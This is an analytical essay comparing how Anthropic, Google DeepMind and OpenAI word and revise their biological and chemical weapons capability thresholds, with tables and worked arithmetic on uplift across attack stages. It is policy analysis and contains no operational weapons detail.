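Anthropic needed a second threshold because version 2.0 required it to confirm, whenever a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, that the model did not also need the next level, ASL-4. But it had not yet said which biological capability would call for ASL-4. In 2023 it had guessed that a model would need ASL-4 if AI had become the main source of national security risk in some major area, or if releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. It expected the final version to bear little resemblance to this guess. Anthropic published CBRN-4 in March 2025 and needed it in May, less than two months later, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3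 (*System card*, 2025).

CBRN-4 also partly closed the gap in the coverage of experts that version 2.0 had created. Its main text covers state programs, so it excludes a private group with its own virologists. The appendix, however, refers only to a team with certain skills, and that team could belong to anyone.

The two texts also differ on speed. A model that halves the time an accomplished state program needs to produce a weapon meets the main text's definition, which explicitly includes faster work, but not the appendix's, because the program was already world-class. Anthropic wrote that it "currently" defined CBRN-4 by the appendix test, so that test is the better guide to how the company would have decided.

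### Versions 3.0 and 3.3: the higher threshold rewritten twice

Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 in February 2026 with a threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons production". Versions 3.1 and 3.2 kept that wording, and Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, keeps the May wording.

| Part | 2.1 (March 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.3 (May 2026) |
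|---|---|---|---|
| Who | State programs with "moderate" resources and expert teams; in the appendix, a team with the skills of new biology PhDs | "Threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programs |
| To do what | Develop weapons | Make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Design, test, prepare and release an agent |
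| Which weapon | CBRN weapons, new or existing | Chemical or biological weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | New chemical or biological weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more |
| How much | "Substantially uplift"; in the appendix, enough to "approximate" a world-class state team | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for one of a small number (Anthropic suggests hundreds) of "world-leading specialists" |
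| Baseline | None of its own | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The February version (3.0) made the threshold easier to reach in one way and much harder in another. "Threat actors" include private groups as well as states, and "significantly help" requires less than bringing junior biologists up to world-class level. But CBRN-4 had no minimum for the damage, and version 3.0 required a weapon with the potential to do far worse than COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

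The May version reversed both changes. It requires much more help from the model, and a less destructive weapon is enough.

In a long blog post, Anthropic explained version 3.0 mostly in terms of what it could promise on its own, and did not discuss the new wording for novel weapons. One of its reasons did concern thresholds: it had found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and biology was its example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

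If ambiguity was the problem, the February wording did not solve it, because it replaced a definite comparison between junior biologists and a world-class team with the word "significantly". The May wording again used a definite comparison. Anthropic's only stated reason in the change log was "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the kind of attack it most wants to prevent.

### Which models each version would catch

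No version is simply stricter than the other two, because each would catch a model that at least one of the others would miss.

| What the model can do | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatly speed up a state program that already has world-class specialists | Yes by the main text, no by the appendix | Only if the weapon could be far worse than COVID-19 | No |
| Bring a state's team of new biology PhDs up to world-class level, so that it can design and release a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes |
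| Significantly help a private expert team to make and release a new agent far worse than COVID-19, though the team still needs a world-leading specialist | No | Yes | No |

In the second row, version 3.3 is close to the 2025 appendix, while the version between them differs from both. Version 3.3 and the appendix start from people who recently finished a doctorate, and the test in both is whether the model can supply what would otherwise have to come from the best specialists in the world.

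Real models are harder to classify under other versions of the thresholds, since Anthropic tested each one against the wording in force at the time. The February wording applied when it judged Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of that threshold because of limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. A team would look to a leading specialist for these skills. The same limitations would keep Mythos Preview below the May threshold, and probably below the appendix test of 2025.

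Anthropic first applied the May wording to Claude Opus 4.8, in a system card published two days after version 3.3 took effect. Anthropic considered the model weaker overall than Mythos Preview and expected it to give only limited uplift to groups that could not already develop such weapons. Anthropic was less sure how much the model might speed up groups that already had the expertise. That uncertainty does not affect the verdict under version 3.3, which does not count faster work by existing experts, but it would have been central under the main text of CBRN-4, at least for state programs.

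Claude Mythos 5 is the model most likely to have crossed the threshold under one version but not another. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the February wording, under which a model had to be able to "significantly help threat actors". It does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold, which also required the help to be with making and deploying weapons far worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic would have had to base its verdict on how destructive the weapons were, whereas the May wording allowed it to concede significant uplift and still place the model below the threshold, as long as the model could not replace a top specialist.

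The newer wording is still ambiguous. Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, below the threshold, but "with some uncertainty".

### A clarification or a revision

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the May rewrite a "clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and one of two minor updates to the policy since its previous system card. It added that its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

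Mowshowitz rejected that description in his review of the card, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026). He called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and saw the rewrite as another weakening of the policy. He noted that Anthropic's own change log correctly calls it a revision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, makes the same objection and connects it to testing. Anthropic had skipped new trials with human participants on the grounds that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview, which it had already cleared. But it had cleared Mythos Preview under the old wording, and Opus 4.8 had scored higher than Mythos Preview on parts of two biological tests.

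Anthropic's remark about its past arguments does little to settle the dispute. The remark would be true even if the critics were right that the new threshold is harder to reach, because any sound argument that a model was below the old threshold would also show that it is below the new one. To show that the two thresholds are equivalent, Anthropic would also need to argue that a model above the old one would be above the new one, and its statement about Mythos 5 gives some reason to doubt that.

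The new threshold is not "strictly harder" to reach, because two of the changes make it easier. A weapon as damaging as COVID-19 now counts, whereas in February it had to be far worse. The new wording also fixes a baseline, so Anthropic cannot discount a model's help by pointing out that rival models of 2026 offer the same. For the models Anthropic has been testing, though, the increase in how much help a model must give probably outweighs both changes. Several of those models can help experts, but Anthropic does not think any of them can replace a leading one.

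The 2025 appendix supports Anthropic's account better. It already described something close to replacing top specialists, and the reasons for clearing Mythos Preview suggest that the company was still thinking in those terms in the spring of 2026. "Clarification" may therefore be an honest word for what Anthropic had meant all along, but it describes the text poorly, because someone who read only the February version could not have known that "significantly help" meant "replace a world-leading specialist".

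The argument over wording reflects a factual disagreement about what stops people from making such weapons. Version 3.3 rests on the claim that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier". Mowshowitz thinks that many barriers together form a layered defense. He doubts that a weapons program needs top specialists, and presumes that a well-funded state would have a chance with only second-tier virologists. He also questions whether a model has to support the entire process to be dangerous.

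Suppose a team must overcome five separate obstacles and has a 50 percent chance at each (the numbers are invented). It succeeds about 3 times in 100, because 0.5^5 is about 0.03. If a model raises each chance to 70 percent, the team succeeds about 17 times in 100, more than five times as often. A threshold about replacing a specialist would not capture this increase, because the model removes no obstacle and replaces nobody. But that threshold measures the right thing if the team can overcome every obstacle except one that only a top specialist can solve, because help with the other four then doesn't improve its chance of success.

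Anthropic could reply that the test in version 3.3 is what the team can accomplish with the model, so help spread over many steps would count if it were enough. But the wording gives no probability of success, so whether a team that succeeds 17 times in 100 "could" do it depends on how the word is read. Mowshowitz's case is weaker where he describes the missing expert as a "Nobel-caliber virologist", because Anthropic's footnote suggests that there are hundreds of suitable specialists, which is a lower standard than a Nobel Prize.

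He thinks the new threshold is too high but accepts that someone could reasonably prefer it. He hoped Anthropic would say so explicitly if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he did not believe it had. The same disclosure would matter more for Mythos 5, a later model that Anthropic itself found much harder to judge.

Anthropic apparently still studies a capability that no longer counts toward its threshold. CBRN-4 explicitly included acceleration, but version 3.3 does not. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, says Anthropic examines whether models can substitute for expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them.

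*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons for Mythos 5 even though it had judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold. The post proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model eases particular bottlenecks. Where there are many barriers, this would work better than a single test of whether a model can replace specialists. It would also give outsiders some of the detail they lost when OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels.

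## Comparing versions: Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, and the three developers side by side

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a level below its CBRN threshold. It had already rewritten that threshold twice and merged two biological thresholds into one.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two levels for biology. A model reached "Bio amateur enablement level 1" if it was capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", and "Bio expert enablement level 1" if it could do the same for experts developing novel threats. Version 2.0 replaced both with a single level, "CBRN uplift 1", defined in terms of low-resourced actors and mass casualties. Version 3.0 reworded that level, and version 3.1 keeps the new wording.

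| Part | 1.0, amateur level (May 2024) | 1.0, expert level (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A "non-expert" | An "expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| To do what | Develop a threat | Develop a threat | Use "dual-use scientific protocols" and so become more able to cause a "mass casualty event" | Whatever the "reference scenarios" involve |
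| Which weapon | Known biological threats able to cause "severe harm" | Novel biological threats that could cause "an incident of high severity" | Any CBRN weapon able to cause mass casualties, such as a self-replicating agent | Any CBRN threat that could do harm "at severe scale" |
| How much | "Significantly" | "Significantly" | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | Uplift that results in "additional expected harm" |
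| Baseline | "Other means" | None stated | No generative AI | No generative AI |

The baseline in the last two columns appears only in footnotes. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, omits the footnotes, so anyone who relies on it will miss the baseline.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind also explained why each level mattered. For the amateur level, it said that amateurs could not use many harmful agents because they did not know how to get or misuse them, and that a model that filled those gaps would expose society to "fatal attacks by malicious amateurs". For the expert level, it said that very few agents can do exceptional harm, and that a model that helped experts enhance one, or discover another as bad, would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. From version 2.0 onward, the company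 uses the matching column of the table to explain how well developers should protect the model's weights, and no longer explains why it chose this level.

### Training and resources

Between versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google DeepMind switched from classifying people by their training to classifying them by their resources. Because training and resources do not always go together, the change affects more cases than the loss of the expert level alone would suggest. The next table is based on a literal reading of the wording and assumes that the model helps a great deal and that the biological agent could kill thousands.

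| Whom the model helps | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur with little money, to make a known agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rich group without scientists, to make a known agent | Yes | No | Only if its funding counts as "medium" |
| A virologist with little money, to make a known agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| A virologist with little money, to make a novel agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rich team of virologists, to make a novel agent | Yes | No | Only if its funding counts as "medium" |

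Version 2.0 therefore excluded anyone with substantial resources, whether or not they were an expert. It counted help to a poorly funded expert working with a known agent, which version 1.0 did not count. Google DeepMind has not defined "low-resourced" and may have meant it to cover a lack of skill as well as a lack of money, in which case the third and fourth rows would be "No" for the later versions.

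Google DeepMind may have chosen low to medium resourced actors because, according to the discussion of security in version 3.0, they are "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". That is a sensible reason to watch them, but it does not answer the company's 2024 case for the expert level, which rested on how bad the worst agents could be. A well-funded laboratory might gain only a little help from a model and still use it to make something far more dangerous than an amateur could.

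### More actors, a vaguer amount of help

Version 3.0 made the threshold easier to reach in three ways. It added medium-resourced actors. It removed the words "significantly" and "substantial", so the text no longer sets a minimum for the help itself. It dropped the reference to scientific protocols, so other kinds of help can count.

The new wording about harm could make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on how one reads "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill 10,000 people, and that a model raises the chance of a successful attack in a given year from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 0.002 × 10,000, or 20 deaths. If the expected harm must itself be severe, and severe means at least 1,000 deaths, the model falls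 far short. It would have to raise the probability by 10 percentage points, fifty times as much as it does. But if the phrase means that severe attacks become more likely, the model has reached the threshold.

The second reading fits the rest of the document better, because Google DeepMind defines all its critical levels as points where models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". On that reading, though, even a tiny increase in probability would meet the threshold, and the company would presumably not apply it so strictly. Unlike OpenAI, it has not put a number on "severe".

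The "reference scenarios" are even harder for an outsider to assess. Google DeepMind wrote that it had developed specific scenarios for each area of risk, but the framework does not describe them. Uplift counts only within those scenarios, so a short list of demanding ones could make the threshold much harder to reach than its wording suggests. The company could also change the list without rewording the threshold.

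### The reasons Google DeepMind gave

Google DeepMind gave no specific reason for dropping the expert level. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, presents three main changes: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for safeguards, and an approach to models that might deceive their operators. It does not mention the new biological wording. A footnote in the framework explains why the company removed another category, the risks of highly autonomous models, but there is no similar footnote for the expert level. The closest the framework comes to an explanation is a remark about future work, included in the AGORA copy: "we have updated our CCLs and underlying threat models from version 1.0".

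Google DeepMind signaled one part of the change in version 1.0, when it named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for inclusion because it was already testing for them. It also expected to add higher levels as models improved, but it has since removed the more advanced of its two biological levels, and "CBRN uplift level 1" still has no level 2.

Google DeepMind gave a general reason for the rewording in version 3.0. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". This suggests a narrower threshold, as does the removal of version 2.0's remark that the critical levels were deliberately conservative. But the published wording covers more people than before and no longer requires that the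 help be significant. If Google DeepMind did narrow the threshold, it must have done so through the scenarios or its reading of "severe", and outsiders can't check either from the framework.

Readers also had no list of changes until version 3.1. Version 3.0 gives only the dates of earlier versions.

### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 introduced the tracked capability level, or TCL, a threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind places a model at the CBRN level if it gives low to medium resourced actors uplift in the reference scenarios, "resulting in material risk of CBRN attacks" that could do harm on that scale. Flynn and colleagues updated their 2025 announcement to say that the level is meant to help the company "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". The change log refers to CBRN TCLs in the plural, but the framework defines only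 one, as *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) points out.

A tracked level and an alert threshold lead to different actions, though they are easy to confuse. An alert threshold is the early-warning point that Google DeepMind sets slightly below each critical level.

| Point reached | What it indicates | What Google DeepMind does |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN tracked level | The model could contribute to significant but not severe harm | Applies safeguards in proportion, assesses the remaining risk, and needs internal approval before external release |
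| Alert threshold | A model may soon reach the critical level | Assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| CBRN critical level | The model could contribute to severe harm | Does everything required at the tracked level, and adds a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and a recommended level of security for the weights |

The company recommends no particular security level for a model that has reached only the CBRN tracked level. It promises to try to inform governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, but only if the model has reached a critical level.

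*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the tracked levels as good practice that other companies should consider. It objects, however, that the CBRN tracked and critical levels differ only in referring to "significant" and "severe" harm, and that Google DeepMind does not explain the distinction. The explanation is indeed missing, but the wording also differs in another way. The critical level refers to "additional expected harm", while the tracked level refers to a "material risk" of attacks. "Material" sets a minimum, though a vague one, and the critical level has no such word. Taken literally, a very small increase in the chance of a catastrophic attack could put a model at the critical level, while an equally small increase in the chance of a minor attack would not put it at the tracked level.

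The tracked level also gives less warning than its place below the critical level suggests. Both levels concern the same attackers, but the tracked level covers a less harmful attack, so it gives early notice only if models make small attacks feasible before large ones. A crude chemical weapon seems likely to become feasible before an epidemic. The order is less clear for two infectious agents that take similar skills to grow but differ greatly in how many people they would kill. The warning levels proposed on LessWrong for Anthropic's thresholds, which are based on bottlenecks, could track progress toward a severe attack more directly.

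Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses the model against the CBRN critical level and the CBRN tracked level in separate sections.

### The three lower thresholds in late 2025

At the end of 2025, the versions in force were OpenAI's from April, Anthropic's version 2.2 from May and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 from September. The table compares OpenAI's High threshold, Anthropic's CBRN-3 and Google DeepMind's only CBRN threshold.

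| Part | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A "novice", meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science or engineering degree | "Low to medium resourced actors", with no mention of training |
| To do what | Create a threat | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Whatever the unpublished scenarios involve |
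| Which weapon | Known biological or chemical threats | CBRN weapons, known or novel, with no minimum harm | CBRN threats, known or novel, that could do severe harm |
| How much | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly help" | Uplift that adds expected harm |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Online resources of 2023 | No generative AI |
| Decision rule | "Holistic judgment"; no rule for unclear evidence | Reached unless the company can show that the model is far enough below | Assessment of how close the model is; no rule for unclear evidence |

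Anthropic's decision rule was the strictest of the three. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 includes the words "cannot rule out" in its draft levels for models that might undermine human control, but not for CBRN, where it could have used a similar rule.

### How far the developers had converged

In its May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that developers had settled on nearly the same biological threshold. It described the published versions as "slight variations" on one core idea, which it called "non-expert uplift". By this standard, a model reaches the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The brief cited the frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

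The collection of thresholds at the end of the brief is weak evidence for this, because the Forum included only thresholds "where there is key consensus" and left out several of Meta's scenarios. The Forum is also an association of the companies whose policies it was describing. Still, the texts agree on some important points. All three developers in the table measure what people can do with a model, rather than what the model knows, and compare that with what people could do without it. Each of the three thresholds would cover a model that enabled a small group of biology graduates, on a modest budget, to make and release a known agent capable of killing thousands.

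They diverge once the example changes. The following table again takes the wording literally and assumes that the model's help is large.

| What the model enables | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates on a modest budget make and release a known agent that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry graduates make and use a known chemical weapon that could kill a dozen people | Yes | Yes | No |
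| A virologist working alone on a small budget makes and releases a novel agent that could kill thousands | No | No | Yes |
| Science graduates with many millions of dollars, but nobody with less, make and release a known agent that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes | Only if their funding counts as "medium" |

The second row would probably reach Google DeepMind's tracked level today, but that level did not exist in 2025. OpenAI might also hesitate over that row because its framework is about severe harm, though its definition of High sets no minimum number of deaths.

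The Forum's claim is weakest in the third row. When the brief appeared, Google DeepMind's threshold concerned a "low-resourced actor" and did not mention expertise. The company had used "non-expert" in version 1.0, which it replaced three months before the brief. The Forum treated a lack of resources as a lack of training. In September 2025 Google DeepMind moved further from the supposed consensus by adding medium-resourced actors.

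Even the frameworks that refer to training differ on who counts as a "non-expert". Amazon's phrase, "non-subject matter expert", could describe a physicist with a doctorate. Anthropic's example is a degree in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject, so a mathematician qualifies, while OpenAI requires the background to be "relevant". The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions matters only if the model must help a typical member of the group. If helping some members is enough, a biology graduate satisfies both.

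The phrase "other available resources" similarly obscures differences between baselines. The Forum compared fixed baselines with moving ones but did not discuss Google DeepMind's baseline, which is in a footnote that the Forum omitted when it printed the company's threshold.

Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, excludes every chatbot, however old, but includes each year's new scientific papers, search engines and laboratory equipment. Suppose researchers publish an easier method of growing an agent in 2024, and a model released in 2025 explains it well. OpenAI's comparison group, limited to the tools of 2021, would not have the method, so all of the resulting advantage would count as uplift from the model. Google DeepMind's group could find the paper, so only the advantage from the model's explanation would count. Rival chatbots do not reduce the uplift that Google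 DeepMind measures, but the company may consider other public models when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

The Forum's claim about the amount of help was the first to go out of date. In May, the Forum reported that every threshold called for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but version 3.0, four months later, used none of these words. Even in May, such vague adjectives were weak evidence that the developers agreed.

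A more modest claim in the brief holds up better. The Forum wrote that there was full consensus only on "the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors". Developers had agreed on a kind of danger to test for, which is useful because they can share methods and compare studies. But a model below one company's threshold could still be above another's.

### Who kept a threshold for experts

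In late 2025, OpenAI (Critical) and Anthropic (CBRN-4) each had a separate threshold for help to experts, but Google DeepMind did not. The Forum lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as having thresholds beyond the shared one, but not Google or Amazon.

Google DeepMind's single threshold may still cover some experts. Anthropic's CBRN-4 refers to "moderately resourced" state programs, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers to "medium resourced" actors. If both companies meant the same level of resources, Google DeepMind's threshold, which it widened in September 2025, includes part of what Anthropic reserved for its higher threshold. But the two terms may describe very different budgets, since a moderate sum for a government would be enormous for a private group.

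Even on the broader reading, a model that helps an amateur make a known agent and one that helps an expert team design a worse agent would both be at Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level 1, with the same recommended security. Under the other two frameworks, the second model could reach a higher threshold and require stronger protection.

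## Checking whether a threshold covers a whole attack or single steps

The three developers' thresholds also differ in how much of an attack they cover. An attack chain is the series of stages from the idea of an attack to the release of an agent. Some thresholds count a model's help only if people get to the end of the chain, while others count help with any one stage. The wording of the two kinds may differ only by an "and" or an "or", but a less capable model can help with a single stage.

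OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a report on an experiment with GPT-4, divides creating a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that helps a great deal with acquisition and not at all with release would reach a threshold about obtaining or releasing an agent. Whether it would reach a threshold about obtaining and releasing an agent depends on what the threshold requires. It would fall short if the model must help with both steps, but it could still qualify if people only have to manage both while using the model, because some of them might need no help with release.

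| Threshold | Words for the stages | Must the help lead to release? | Could help with one stage be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold, main table | "create/obtain and deploy" | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic, lower threshold, 2025 appendix | "obtaining, producing, or deploying" | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, since May 2026 | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Yes | Yes, if the team can do the rest |
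| OpenAI, High | "create" | No | Yes, if the novice can do the rest of the work of creating it |
| OpenAI, Critical, automation | "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" | No | No, the model must complete a cycle itself |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 levels | "develop" | No | Yes, if the person can do the rest of the development |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | None, only "expected harm" | Yes, in most cases, because harm requires it | Yes, if it makes a completed attack more likely |

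### Anthropic's "and" and "or"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) words the CBRN-3 threshold in two ways. In the main table, the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. In the appendix, it must help them with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. The policy calls the table a summary and refers readers to the appendix for the full thresholds, so the appendix's "or" probably takes precedence. But the appendix then compares what attackers "could achieve" with and without the model, which sounds more like a test of the overall result.

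According to a footnote, when the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgment of its chief executive or of the officer responsible for the policy, and aims to clarify the text in the next update. That update, version 2.2, kept both phrases.

The choice between "or" and "and" mattered because Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under "or", it had to show this separately for obtaining, producing and deploying, and an unclear result for any of them would count as reaching the threshold. If "and" meant that the model had to help throughout, Anthropic needed to show only that the model gave little help with one essential stage.

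Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the appendix and kept the table's wording, "create/obtain and deploy". As written, the lower threshold therefore became harder to reach, although its main sentence kept the same verbs.

For novel weapons, version 3.0 also had "create/obtain and deploy". Anthropic replaced this in May with "end-to-end agent design and deployment", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the phrase. Under the rest of the definition, the model has to replace scarce expertise, and the team has to complete the process while using it. A model that filled one gap in the team's expertise could therefore reach the threshold if the team could do everything else, although "end-to-end" might suggest that the model must help at every stage. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection that a model need not support the entire process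 to be dangerous.

### OpenAI's "create"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) describes its biological and chemical category as covering capabilities that make weapons easier to create and use, but its High threshold requires only that novices can "create" a known threat. A model that helped a novice produce a finished agent would be High even if it gave no help with releasing the agent. In this respect, High is easier to reach than Anthropic's lower threshold under that threshold's main wording.

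It is uncertain how much easier, because OpenAI does not specify when a "threat" exists. If an agent counts as a threat as soon as someone has enough of it, the threshold covers three of the five stages. If the agent must also be in a usable form, the threshold covers four.

At Critical, the automation test refers to a "full" cycle, but the "and/or" between engineering and synthesis means that a model could meet the literal wording by completing only the engineering. Neither term clearly includes release. OpenAI's 2023 framework already used "create" and described the cycle in much the same way, so this part of the wording cannot explain a change in OpenAI's verdicts.

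OpenAI treats cyberattacks differently in the same table. A model is rated High there if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which may be only part of an operation. OpenAI could have written a similar threshold for biology, and the framework does not explain why it didn't.

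### Google DeepMind's "expected harm"

Every version of Google DeepMind's framework describes this area of risk as models assisting in the "development, preparation and/or execution" of an attack or threat. That phrase only defines the area of risk, and the thresholds, called critical capability levels, have their own wording. A reader could easily mistake the phrase for a threshold because it resembles Anthropic's "or".

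In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), both biological levels concerned people who "develop" threats. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) combined a step (scientific protocols) with a result (mass casualties), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept only a result. The threshold thus moved from making a weapon to harming people with it, which made it harder to reach in this respect.

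A threshold defined by expected harm could still cover help with a single stage of an attack, because anything that makes a completed attack more likely increases expected harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) supports this reading. It treats a model below all the levels as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities to "substantially contribute" to the dangerous scenarios. A model can contribute to an attack without guiding all of it.

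The unpublished reference scenarios determine where the attack chain begins. If the attackers in a scenario already have a biological agent, there is less work left for the model to help with than if they start with only an idea.

### Testing stages to judge a result

In the GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Each participant completed tasks covering parts of the whole process. OpenAI assessed uplift across the five stages in accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the work. It found mild improvements in accuracy and completeness.

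The experiment measured how well people could find and use information, but not how many could complete the whole chain, since nobody had to make anything and then use it in the next stage. OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether novices can create a threat, so anyone applying it to this experiment has to infer that from the scores for separate stages.

A simple average across the stages is not enough. In a made-up example, 1,000 groups attempt a chain of five stages, A to E, which do not correspond to OpenAI's. Without the model, a group has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the first four stages but only a 5 percent chance of passing E, the bottleneck. If success at one stage has no bearing on success at another, the chance of completing the chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2 percent.

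If the model adds 10 percentage points wherever it helps, the chance of success rises to 90 percent at any of the first four stages and to 15 percent at stage E.

| Where the model helps | Groups that succeed, if failures are independent | Groups that succeed, if the same groups tend to fail everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20 | 50 |
| A only | 23 | 50 |
| A, B, C and D | 33 | 50 |
| E only | 61 | 150 |
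| All five stages | 98 | 150 |

A model that helps with the first four stages has an average gain of 8 points across the chain, while one that helps only with stage E has an average gain of 2. But if failures at different stages are independent, the second model enables about three times as many additional groups to succeed. Ranking the models by average gain would therefore make the less dangerous one appear more dangerous.

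The last column assumes the opposite extreme, that any group able to complete E can also complete every other stage. Fifty groups then succeed without the model, and help with the first four stages adds nothing, because the groups that fail there would have failed at E anyway. Real cases probably fall between the two columns, because money, equipment and laboratory skill affect several stages at once, but each stage also has problems of its own.

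The uplift also depends on whether failures are independent. A model that helps at all five stages multiplies the number of successes by 4.8 if they are, and by 3 in the extreme case. A developer that multiplies its stage scores together may therefore overstate the uplift and understate how many people could succeed without the model.

The example gives each group only one try. If a group notices a failure at E and tries once more, its chance of getting through E rises from 5 percent to almost 10 percent, assuming the two tries are independent. A model that helps people notice their mistakes could nearly double the number of completed chains without making any single try more likely to succeed. A test that scored only first attempts would not measure this effect.

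Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production as a chain of tasks in which one failure can ruin the product. In such a chain, improving one task is worth more when people do the others well. In the independent version of the example, 10 points at stage E add about 40 successes when the model helps only there, and about 65 when it also helps with the first four stages. The same help with one stage can therefore become more dangerous as other tools improve the rest of the chain.

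### The case for covering the whole chain

Someone who completes one stage of an attack and then gets stuck has usually harmed nobody, so a threshold that covers the whole attack is more closely tied to harm than one that covers a single step. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same advantage in thresholds based on particular threat scenarios, which connect a model's capabilities directly to possible harm.

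A threshold for single steps could also include too many models. Growing microorganisms is ordinary laboratory work, and any good biology tutor will help with some part of it. If significant help with any stage crossed the threshold, a developer might have to restrict students' and researchers' access to a model that brought nobody much closer to completing an attack.

Developers cannot observe the result they have to judge, and the Forum concedes that comprehensive, realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects waiting to see whether a biological threat event occurs before deciding what safeguards are sufficient.

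A verdict about the whole chain will therefore rest on tests of its parts, and the developer will have to decide how to combine the results. The developer can also argue that people would probably fail at a stage it has not tested. That argument is weak under a rule that the developer must show a model to be below the threshold, because an untested stage provides no evidence. It could succeed under OpenAI's "holistic judgment", so whole-chain wording is much safer with the stricter rule.

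### The case for counting single steps

An attacker may lack only one skill. In the made-up example, help with E alone tripled the number of successes. Attackers also differ in what they lack, and a threshold that counts significant help with any stage covers all of them without requiring the developer to guess which gap matters.

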